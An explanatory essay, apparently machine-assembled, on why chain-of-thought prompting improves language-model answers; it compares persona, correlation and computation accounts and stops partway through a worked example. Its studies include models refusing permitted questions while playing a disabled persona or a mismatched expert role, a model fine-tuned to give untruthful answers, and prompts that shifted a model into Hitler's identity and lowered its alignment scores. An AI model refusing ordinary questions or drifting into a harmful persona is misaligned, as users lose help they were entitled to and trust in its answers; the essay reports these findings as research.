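# Why chain-of-thought prompting helps: an imitated careful author, or reasoning text that goes with correct answers

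## What chain-of-thought prompting is and what has to be explained

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a language model to write intermediate steps before it gives its answer. The user can place a few worked examples ahead of the question or add an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and showed that it could more than triple a large model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems. They used the same model and changed only the prompt. Researchers still disagree about why this produces more correct answers, including the basic question of whether the written steps help to produce the answer or merely accompany it.

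### How a language model comes to write steps

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. When the model is used to answer a question, the prompt is the beginning of the text and the answer is part of the continuation.

The experiments on prompting use models at different stages of training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of its training text, so it may continue a bare question with an answer or with another question, as on an exam sheet. A post-trained model is a base model trained further to follow instructions or act as an assistant. A reasoning model is a post-trained model that has also gone through reinforcement learning (training by reward), so that it writes long passages of working before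 it answers. OpenAI's o1 introduced this kind of training, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026); DeepSeek-R1 brought it to models whose weights anyone can download, and Qwen3 has a switch that turns the working on or off. All of these models still produce text one token at a time, and training changes which continuations are likely.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, illustrate the effect with a word problem they gave GPT-3. A juggler has 16 balls. Half of them are golf balls, and half of those are blue. The model has to work out how many blue golf balls there are. When the prompt ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", the model continued with 8, which is wrong. When it ended with "Let's think step by step", the model wrote that there are 16 balls, that half of them are golf balls, which makes 8, and that half of those are blue, which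 makes 4. The wrong answer is the number of golf balls, an intermediate result in the correct solution.

A rationale is the written steps between the question and the answer. A trigger phrase is an instruction that elicits a rationale without any examples. A demonstration is a solved example, with or without a rationale, that the user places before the real question. A prompt with demonstrations is called "few-shot", and one without them is called "zero-shot".

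When a model meets a trigger phrase, it continues with ordinary next-word prediction and does not start a special reasoning procedure. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrates this with a question about the price of apples. Once the prompt asks for an explanation, the response opens by announcing a step-by-step breakdown, and the model then predicts the steps word by word. Kojima and colleagues ran the model twice for each question. In the first run, it wrote a rationale. They then appended "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the question and the rationale, and the model completed that sentence, so the final answer was a continuation of text that the model had largely written itself.

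### The results of 2022

In one demonstration used by Wei and colleagues, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first works out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to answer a new question about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. It answered 27 after the ordinary version, but after the chain-of-thought version it wrote out the steps and reached the correct answer, 9.

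With eight such demonstrations, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 57% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that was trained for the task and used a second model to check its solutions. PaLM solved only 18% when the demonstrations had no rationales, so the improvement comes from the rationales. Wei and colleagues also tested prompts that kept only one ingredient of a rationale, such as its length or its equation, to find out which ingredient mattered.

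The gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical rationales and did worse than they did with ordinary demonstrations. The gain was tiny or negative on single-step problems. Wei and colleagues also read a sample of rationales from LaMDA 137B, another Google model. All but two of the 50 that ended in the correct answer were sound. They also read 50 that ended in a wrong answer, and 46% of these were correct except for a minor slip, such as an arithmetic error or a missing step.

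Kojima and colleagues showed in the same year that the demonstrations were unnecessary. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues presumed to have 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions, so the best-known figures for the trigger phrase do not come from a base model. MultiArith, in the table below, is a set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

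| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | MultiArith (% correct) | GSM8K (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight demonstrations without rationales | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Trigger phrase, no demonstrations | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight demonstrations with rationales | 93.0 | 48.7 |

One general-purpose sentence raised accuracy far more than eight examples that showed only answers. PaLM 540B also improved, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K, as did the original GPT-3, which had no instruction training. The sentence's exact wording mattered considerably.

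Some of the other gains in the study are less solid than these. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below chance, which suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. When Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with "The answer is", accuracy without steps was already 54.3% and the gain disappeared. On MultiArith, the same change raised the baseline only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so the main result still holds. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the trigger phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

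### Where the gain stands now

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough survey of where the method helps, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points in symbolic reasoning (manipulating symbols by rule, as a program would), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other kinds of task, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Steps also helped on a few datasets outside mathematics and logic, including StrategyQA and a set of murder mysteries, both of which were designed to require several steps.

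These models date from 2024 or earlier, but later work finds roughly the same boundary. *Post-Reasoning* (2026), drawing on a benchmark of when extra reasoning helps, lists algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games among the tasks that benefit. It lists simple factual retrieval and general knowledge among those that benefit little or get worse. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how individual people had answered surveys. Turning on written reasoning changed their accuracy by at most 2 points and made predictions 3 to 21 times slower.

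The apparent size of the gain also depends on the comparison condition. Sprague and colleagues told the model in that condition to answer immediately, and checked that it did. But many post-trained models write steps without being asked, and if the experimenter lets them, the trigger phrase adds little. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran that comparison on GSM8K with three models.

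| Model | Question only (%) | With trigger phrase (%) | Best result with demonstrations from the dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Mathstral, which its developers trained for multi-step mathematics, and Qwen each gain about 2 points from the phrase. Llama, a general assistant that sometimes gives an answer first, gains 14. All three models are small and date from 2024, so we can't assume the figures hold for the strongest models of 2026. The Llama result does show that a model with 8 billion parameters can now benefit from written steps, whereas Wei and colleagues saw no benefit below roughly 100 billion. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the method still needs a sufficiently large model, but that the required size is shrinking.

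Demonstrations have done worse than the trigger phrase. With them, Mathstral scored almost 10 points lower than it did on the bare question. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the model has to adapt to an unfamiliar style and answer format, which distracts it from the problem. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) kept an instruction to reason step by step in every prompt and varied only the demonstrations. These did not noticeably help strong models on GSM8K or on MATH, a harder benchmark, but older or weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B still improved clearly. Cheng and colleagues also traced part of the apparent benefit to scoring. The usual script took the last number in the output as the answer, so it misjudged answers in other formats, and the demonstrations taught the model the format the script expected.

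Developers give conflicting advice about telling reasoning models to "think step by step." OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, says the instruction is unnecessary for reasoning models and can sometimes hinder them. The official guidelines for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ recommend adding "Please reason step by step" to math questions, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) followed them in its experiments.

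The steps themselves still matter. In *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 85.7% on GSM8K with its thinking phase and 72.7% when the experimenters skipped it. On MATH-500, a sample of harder problems, the scores were 83.8% and 68.6%. Even with the phase skipped, the model wrote an average of 261 tokens per GSM8K question, against 2,455 with it. These results therefore compare long working with short working, and the gap might well be larger if the model wrote no working at all. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning within a single pass through the network.

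Longer reasoning does not always help, even on symbolic tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tested operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B with one demonstration scored 0.899 without its thinking mode and 0.819 with it. According to the paper, long rationales introduce variation in the output format, which does more harm than good when a model's score is already close to perfect.

An explanation of chain-of-thought prompting has to account for its uneven effect. Adding a few generic words to the prompt could quadruple an older model's accuracy on multi-step arithmetic but do nothing for its general knowledge. The same words now add little to a model that writes out steps without being asked, though such a model still becomes less accurate when much of that working is removed.

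### Notation and the three accounts

Let *q* stand for the question, *r* for the rationale, *a* for the answer and *t* for whatever the user adds to the question, whether a trigger phrase or demonstrations. A direct answer is the case where *r* is empty. The probability that the model gives answer *a* is then a sum over all the rationales it might write first:

p(a | q, t) = Σ_r p(r | q, t) × p(a | q, t, r)

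The bar means "given". The first factor is the probability of a particular rationale, given the question and the addition. The second is the probability of the answer once that rationale is in the text. In the juggler problem, with the direct prompt, the model has to make "4" the most likely token right after the question. With the trigger phrase, the text just before the answer already contains "8 golf balls" and the statement that half of them are blue.

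A further variable, *z*, stands for the author: the kind of writer, with a certain competence, care and style, whose text the model is producing. Another word for this is persona. It enters as a second sum:

p(r, a | q, t) = Σ_z p(z | q, t) × p(r, a | q, t, z)

Here p(z | q, t) is the weight on each kind of author, given the prompt. Both equations are ordinary probability theory and are compatible with every explanation. The second equation doesn't imply that a network contains a component corresponding to *z*, which would have to be tested by experiment.

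The notation separates two effects a prompt can have. It can change what kind of text the model is continuing, so that a question that might have come from a hasty forum post now looks like part of a careful solution. It can also lead the model to write text that it then uses to predict later tokens, as when the second step of the juggler problem uses the 8 from the first.

On the persona account, a step-by-step prompt helps because the model infers a more reliable author and imitates them, including their correct answers. In the notation, *t* moves weight towards values of *z* that represent careful or competent writers.

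According to the correlation account, reasoning-style text in the training data was more often followed by correct answers, and the model reproduces that association. It doesn't need to estimate who is writing.

The computation account attributes the benefit to the content of *r*. The written steps hold intermediate results, which later steps use to reach an answer that the model could not reliably have produced directly.

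These names are descriptive labels, not necessarily ones used by people who hold some version of these views. The accounts are also compatible. A trigger phrase might make the model more likely to imitate a careful author, careful authors might tend to write out their working, and the final answer might then depend on the numbers in that working. The question is how much of the gain each account explains, and for which models and tasks.

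## The persona account, on which the prompt changes whom the model imitates

A language model learns from text written by many people, some of whom are right more often than others. The model has to allow for this difference to predict the text well, and the persona account builds on this.

In its simplest form, the account treats the model's answer as an average over possible authors:

p(a | q, t) = Σ_z p(z | q, t) × p(a | q, z)

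This is the earlier equation for authors with the rationale left out and one more assumption, that once we fix the author *z*, the added text *t* has no further effect on the answer. In this pure version of the account, *t* can only change how much weight each author gets. By Bayes' rule, p(z | q, t) is proportional to p(z | q) × p(t | q, z), the author's previous weight multiplied by the probability that such an author would write *t*.

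### A worked example

Suppose that careful and careless authors are equally common, and that careful ones answer some kind of question correctly 80% of the time and careless ones 20%. A model that averages over them will be right 50% of the time. Suppose also that 30% of careful authors write something like "Let's think step by step" before they answer, but only 5% of careless authors do. Out of 1,000 authors, 150 careful ones and 25 careless ones use the phrase. If the prompt contains the phrase, the probability that the author is careful is 150/175, or about 86%. The model's accuracy then rises to 6/7 × 80% + 1/7 × 20%, or about 71%.

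These figures are invented, but they show what the size of the gain depends on. A phrase used by 3% of careful authors and 0.5% of careless ones would work just as well, because the ratio is the same as 30 to 5. The gain also depends on the starting share of careful authors. If only one author in ten were careful, the same phrase would raise accuracy from 26% to 44%. If both groups were equally accurate on the question, the phrase would not change accuracy.

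The accuracy in this example is an average over authors, so it can approach the careful author's 80% but never exceed it, however strongly the prompt points to that author. A real model is limited by how well its network can predict the best author's direct answers, and it may be right much less often than that author. For example, a mathematician who publishes only the number "4" may have filled a page with working first, but the model never sees that page and has to predict "4" straight after the question.

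The pure version of the persona account therefore implies that the model can already give the right answer without any steps, but that the bare question doesn't elicit it. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 would have to be able to answer at least 78.7% of the questions this way. Yet eight examples with correct answers but no reasoning raised its score only to 33.8%, although they should have been good evidence of a reliable author.

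A mixed version drops the assumption that *t* works only by changing the weights. In this version, careful authors write out steps and get more answers right because of them. Suppose careful authors are right 95% of the time when they write steps, and writing steps doesn't help careless authors. With the weights from the example, accuracy is about 84%, which is above the earlier limit of 80%.

In this version, there may be no single way to divide the gain between the two accounts. The change of author alone adds 21 points, and the steps alone, with the weights still equal, add 7.5, but together they add 34. The remaining 5 or so points appear only when both are present, because the steps help careful authors and the phrase has made careful authors more likely.

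### Where the idea comes from

Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model that predicts the next word can infer properties of the likely author of the text so far, and that these inferences shape what it writes. He illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single, unnamed author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, another third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other.

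Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each. The encyclopedia as a whole was inconsistent, but most of the articles the network generated were consistent. Of these generated articles, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. The network never saw a label for the type of author, but by the fifth token of an article, a simple linear classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of the output came from that author's beliefs, so the network's representation of the author controlled what it wrote.

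He found something similar in earlier work on real text. Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

Another of Andreas's examples is closer to what a prompt does. He described a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum chamber and had text-davinci-002 complete a sentence about what an observer named Pat predicts. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that both would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and then explained why this was incorrect. The model could evidently produce the right answer in both cases, and the description of Pat determined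 whether Pat's prediction was right. Pat is a character in the text, not its author, but the persona account relies on a prompt controlling the imitated author's answers in the same way.

Starting in 2022, some writers on AI safety compared the model to a simulator that can run many characters. On this view, training for prediction rewards realistic text, whether or not it is true. A model that is better at predicting careless people reproduces their mistakes more accurately, so a user who wants correct answers has to write a prompt that a correct answer would realistically follow.

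Anthropic researchers have since extended the idea to post-trained models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a base model learns to simulate many personas and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. The paper does not claim that the basic idea is original. Its evidence includes a study that found a direction in the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) that separates Assistant-like behaviour from other behaviour. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans.

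If the persona account is right, the trigger phrase should help a post-trained model less, because the model already puts most of its probability on a competent author. That fits the gains of about 2 points that Pushkin and colleagues measured for two of their three models. But these models also write out reasoning steps without being asked, which could explain the small gains without the persona account.

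Marks and colleagues also distinguish errors that belong to the persona from errors caused by the limits of the underlying network. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the writer may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Similarly, GPT-3 may have answered 8 in the juggler problem because it was imitating someone who makes that slip, or because the network was unable to compute 4 at that point in the text. Only the first would be an error of persona, which a change of author could correct. Marks and colleagues think that when an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the cause is probably the limits of the network.

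In one example, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, with its thinking mode on, whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concluded in its rationale that it was, but began its reply by calling the equation incorrect, then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the network models the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because such questions look like tricks. If so, a trait of the persona briefly overrode a correct rationale. They leave open whether models treat their rationales as part of the Assistant's behaviour or as a computation used to produce it. In its summary of the work, Anthropic adds that longer and more intensive post-training could make future systems less persona-like, and that the amount of post-training already rose substantially during 2025.

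It is also unclear what a persona is. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that are correlated in the pretraining data. If so, the persona account is close to the correlation account. They differ on whether the style of the text still helps predict whether the answer is correct once the author is known.

### Truthful and untruthful authors

The persona account also requires that a model infer how reliable an author is. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models do this for truthfulness. They assume that no source is truthful about everything, so a model can form a general notion of truthful text only if truthful sources resemble one another, perhaps in their formality or in the facts they agree on. They call each source an agent and a group of similar agents a persona. They propose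 that the model infers the persona from the context and continues the text accordingly.

They first tested whether the truthfulness of a model's answer can be predicted from its internal state before it answers. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. They trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict from Alpaca's activations on the question alone whether its answer would be truthful. The probe reached an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%. It did no better than chance on the instruction that preceded every question, and it improved as it received more of the question. A probe on the finished answer did only slightly better.

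Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe detects the style of the question or a false assumption in it. It may instead detect difficulty, because Alpaca knows the answers to some questions and not to others. When the researchers checked whether topic could explain the result, the probe beat chance in five of the six largest categories. That makes topic an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out difficulty, which can vary among questions on the same topic.

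Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence. They fine-tuned Alpaca on either truthful or untruthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. As controls, they fine-tuned it on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets. They also tested every version on a separate set of misconceptions from BigBench.

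| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge (% truthful) | TruthfulQA, human judges (% truthful) | BigBench misconceptions, human judges (% truthful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Learning that blood type has no influence on personality shouldn't teach a model anything about climate, so the large changes on unrelated questions suggest that training altered something more general. The control datasets show that practice at answering questions doesn't explain these changes. The model also improved on whole categories left out of training, and training on 20% of the data worked about as well as training on 80%. Putting twenty truthful examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, also improved its answers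 substantially, although ten examples did not.

Some of this may come from a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could score well by learning to contradict the question. The BigBench tests, meant to guard against this, gave mixed results. Training on untruthful answers clearly lowered the score, but the 5-point gain from training on truthful ones is well within the margin of error.

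Joshi and colleagues tested whether the structure of the training text matters by training small networks from scratch on made-up arithmetic. Each equation began with the name of an agent, and each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. In one version of the data, some agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and others did so at most 20% of the time. In the other version, every agent was truthful about some operators and untruthful about the rest, so there was no group of generally truthful agents.

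The experimenters then had each network complete an agent's equations for an operator that agent had never used in the training data. The network trained on data with a truthful group gave true answers for an agent that had been truthful so far and false answers for one that had been untruthful. The answers of the network trained without such a group did not follow this pattern. It gave false answers even for the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent in training had been wrong about that operator. Both networks' training data included the true meaning of every operator, so the difference came from how the true answers were distributed among authors.

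Joshi and colleagues also asked whether the network picks a persona and then computes that persona's answer, or computes both answers and then picks one. Just before the network answered, probes could recover the true answer with 92 to 100% accuracy and the false one with 79 to 96%, depending on the agent. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. The network had apparently computed both answers and then picked one based on the agent's name.

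The pure persona account needs this mechanism, but it is doubtful that it carries over to the problems where chain-of-thought prompting helps most. In the made-up arithmetic, the true and false answers were equally easy to compute because each took a single operation. With a word problem that has several steps, the network may be unable to compute the correct answer in one pass, and then it has no correct answer to choose. Joshi and colleagues point out that they built the equal difficulty into the data, and that real models have to infer the author from the text without being given a name. They also define untruthful text as plausible misinformation and exclude blatant errors. Their results are about misconceptions that people repeat online, while a wrong answer to a new word problem is usually a slip that nobody has written before.

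### Identities picked up from the prompt

Experiments from 2026 show more directly that a prompt can change whom a model imitates. Berczi, Kim and colleagues put up to 32 short questions and answers in the prompt, each giving a harmless fact about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace or his taste in music. No single fact identified him. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, for its name, its parents' names, and where and when it was born. With about six facts in the prompt, the model answered as Hitler half the time, and by fifteen it almost always did.

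Its answers to unrelated questions also changed. A score for how well its answers matched ordinary human values fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. The facts in the prompt contained no political or moral opinions, so those in the answers must have come from what the model had learned about the man.

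The share of answers in character followed an S-shaped curve as the number of facts grew, as the author equation predicts. In the worked example, the trigger phrase multiplied the odds of a careful author by 6, from 1:1 to 6:1. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise them to 36:1. Each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, so the probability rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. Berczi and colleagues took their model from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which had found similar curves in three smaller post-trained models. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tries to estimate the weight on each persona from the network's hidden states as the statements accumulate.

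Formatting alone can also change whom the model imitates. Berczi and colleagues put the facts about Hitler between formatting tags and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers typical of an AI assistant. The model then answered as Hitler nearly every time the new question had tags, and stayed closer to its usual self when it didn't. Swapping the tags reversed the effect. A trigger phrase could plausibly work the same way, as a surface feature associated with one kind of author, although in this experiment the model learned the association from the prompt itself.

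The method failed with several other sets of facts. Up to 90 answers that used old bird names, or that named German cities or Israeli dishes, produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the prompt has to point to a persona that the training text already represents well. "Someone who solves problems carefully" might meet that condition, but it is a much vaguer character than a famous dictator, and nobody has plotted such a curve for it.

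Stronger training also makes a persona harder to change. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same kind of facts, then tried to undo the change by putting ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. The prompt recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two rounds of training, but only 14% after five. Developers train an Assistant persona far more thoroughly than this, so we should expect a single sentence in the prompt to shift it only slightly.

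It is not settled what these models are doing when they take on an identity. Berczi and colleagues report early signs that the model sometimes answers as if it knew it was playing a part. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on the internals of two models to tell true statements from false ones. They then applied the probes while the models played historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible aether carries light.

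A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the assigned person in every test, but neither this prompt nor a list of biographical facts changed the probe's scores much. Even when Sturgeon and colleagues trained the model on 300 answers in character, the scores of falsehoods that the person would have believed moved only 0.05 of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. These falsehoods still scored higher than others on the same topics that the person would have rejected, so the personas had some effect. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

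These results fit the idea that a persona affects which of the network's existing answers the model gives. A model playing Darwin keeps its modern knowledge but gives answers that differ from it. If an ordinary prompt similarly kept the model from giving a correct answer it already had, a better persona could get the model to give it. The results don't suggest that a persona can supply an answer the network lacks.

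### Naming the author

If step-by-step prompts work by suggesting a reliable author, naming one should also help. Joshi and colleagues note that by 2023 other researchers had found that a professor persona could make a model's answers more truthful. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues tested a wider range of roles with Vicuna-13B, a small post-trained model, in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023). They gave the model multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and asked which answer it would choose if it were, for example, a high school computer science expert. The model did better when the expert's field matched the subject of the question than when it didn't.

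In many tests of roles, any improvement could come from written steps, because a model told to be a mathematics teacher may start explaining its working. Salewski and colleagues avoided this problem by taking whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability as its next token. The model had no room to write steps, and the role still mattered. But a difference between experts could reflect harm from the wrong role as much as help from the right one. In a separate game of repeated choices between two options, the model also earned less when playing a child of 2 or 4 than when playing someone of 13 or 20.

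In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach to written steps and told the model to show its work in every condition. They assigned 19 social identities, such as a religion, a gender or a political affiliation, to GPT-3.5 and tested it on 24 datasets. None of these identities affects whether a person can solve the problems, but most of them lowered the model's accuracy. As a physically disabled person or a religious person, the model scored more than 35% lower than it did as "a human". Its score as "a human" was no different from its score with no persona.

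For the disabled persona, 58% of the errors were refusals in which the model claimed that such a person couldn't answer. These refusals are evidence of stereotypes in the model but reveal little about its reasoning. However, Gupta and colleagues also found more mistakes when the model did attempt the problem. A persona can therefore reduce the accuracy of written reasoning even when the instruction to reason stays the same. The study found much less evidence that a persona can increase it.

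More recent models show the same asymmetry. In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Google on 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry. They ran each question 25 times with each prompt. On the science questions, telling the model it was a world-class expert didn't reliably help any of the six, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the second set, expert roles helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, by up to about 9 points. The other five models showed nine significant losses and no significant gains.

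Roles that implied ignorance often made models perform worse. On the science questions, o4-mini did worse as a layperson, a young child and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. But Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by almost 10 points as a young child. When the same model was given the role of an expert in the wrong field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

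The author equation predicts much of this asymmetry, so the result counts less heavily against the persona account than it first appears to. If post-training has already put 95% of the weight on the careful authors in the earlier example, accuracy is 77%. A prompt that shifts all the weight to careful authors can then add only 3 points, while one that shifts it all to careless authors takes away 57. Basil and colleagues also told the models in every condition, including the baseline, that they were very intelligent assistants, which left an expert role even less to add. And o3-mini and o4-mini are reasoning models, which already work in steps, so the role couldn't help them by eliciting steps.

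Defenders of the persona account can also reply that a stated role is weak evidence about who wrote a text. Real physicists seldom announce that they are world-class experts, and the people who write such sentences are often not physicists. If careful and careless authors were equally likely to follow that sentence, it would not change how much weight the model gives to each kind of author. Style is harder to fake, and in Kojima and colleagues' prompts, "Let's think step by step" stood at the beginning of the answer, where it reads as the author's own words. *PICLe* (2024), a method for eliciting a chosen persona, relies on the same idea. It selects examples that are much more probable under a model fine-tuned on that persona than under the original model, and so ignores any description of the author in the text.

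This reply is less convincing for post-trained models, which clearly do respond to stated roles. A system prompt alone made Llama answer as a named historical figure every time, and a single sentence about a toddler lowered o4-mini's score. The better explanation for why expert roles fail is that these models already imitate a competent author. If so, a change of author can't explain much of what they gain from written steps.

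The persona account still has difficulty explaining the pattern of gains across tasks in older models, which had more room to improve. A more reliable author should know more facts and repeat fewer misconceptions, so the trigger phrase should have helped with general knowledge as well as arithmetic. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy on everyday knowledge while quadrupling it on multi-step arithmetic. The phrase could suggest a careful author rather than a more knowledgeable one, and care makes little difference when a person either knows a fact or doesn't. That would fit the findings, but care helps people with arithmetic largely because they work through the intermediate results, and a model imitating a careful author would have to do the same to benefit.

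## The correlation account, on which worked-out text more often ends in a correct answer

According to the correlation account, a correct answer to a given question is more common in the training text after a rationale than without one. The model learns this association, so prompting it to write in a reasoning style also makes a correct answer more likely.

If C means that the answer is correct and S means that steps come before it, the claim about text is

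p(C | q, S) > p(C | q, no S)

where both probabilities are frequencies in the training text. The inequality compares answers to the same question *q*, and it leaves open why steps and correctness go together.

For the association to help a model, the network must already be able to identify the right answer, at least roughly, and must give that answer more probability after text that looks like reasoning. This is because a model predicts a particular string, such as "4" in the juggler problem, rather than "a correct answer" as such, and perhaps nobody has ever written an answer to that problem before. If the network has to work out the answer from the steps, the computation account describes the process better. On multi-step arithmetic, the network may be unable to identify the right answer before the steps are written, so the pure correlation account has the same weakness there as the pure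 persona account.

### Whether the association exists

There are good reasons to expect worked-out text to end in a correct answer more often than text that gives only the answer. Textbook authors print worked solutions, and editors check them. On a forum, people who have solved a problem can show their working, which people who are guessing don't have. Writing the steps down also gives people a chance to notice mistakes.

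But plenty of text doesn't fit the correlation between worked steps and correct answers. Students post their homework attempts, with the steps, because they got the wrong answer. Cranks write long, invalid proofs that the circle can be squared. The answer key at the back of a textbook often has no steps and is nearly always right.

People also write out their reasoning mainly for hard questions. This can reverse the correlation in the text as a whole, even if steps go with better answers to every single question. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 answers to easy questions and 1,000 answers to hard ones:

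| Questions | Answers with steps | Correct | Answers without steps | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| Hard | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| All | 900 | 495 (55%) | 1,100 | 870 (79%) |

A model that learned only the overall pattern would predict more mistakes after a rationale. For the link between worked-out text and correct answers to help, the model has to account for the question's difficulty, which it can partly estimate from the wording.

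A search found no direct count of how often answers in web text are correct with and without reasoning. The nearest measurements come from studies that asked people to explain their answers, and they relate correctness to the length of the explanation. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), crowd workers looked for faults in Java code. Answers with the shortest quarter of explanations were right 56% of the time, compared with 65%, 66% and 64% for the other three quarters. Answers with the shortest explanations were also right less often within most of the individual pieces of code, so differences in difficulty between the pieces don't explain the whole gap.

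*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) analysed 82 written explanations from a question-answering task and found no significant link between length and correctness. People who spent less time on a question were slightly more likely to get it right, as we would expect if hard questions take longer. Neither study provides much evidence about the web, where people choose whether to explain an answer. The claim about training text is plausible but remains an assumption.

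### Two worlds with the same correlation

Even if the association exists, it may only reflect who writes out steps. In each of two hypothetical worlds, answers with steps are correct 70% of the time and answers without steps 50% of the time.

In the careful-author world, half of the authors are careful and half are careless. Careful authors are right 80% of the time and careless ones 40%, whether or not they write steps. But careful authors write steps 75% of the time and careless ones only 25%. Out of 1,000 answers, 500 have steps. Careful authors wrote 375 of these and got 300 right, and careless authors wrote 125 and got 50 right. In total, 350 of the 500 answers with steps are right, or 70%. Of the 500 answers without steps, 250 are right, or 50%, with 100 of those from careful authors and 150 from careless ones.

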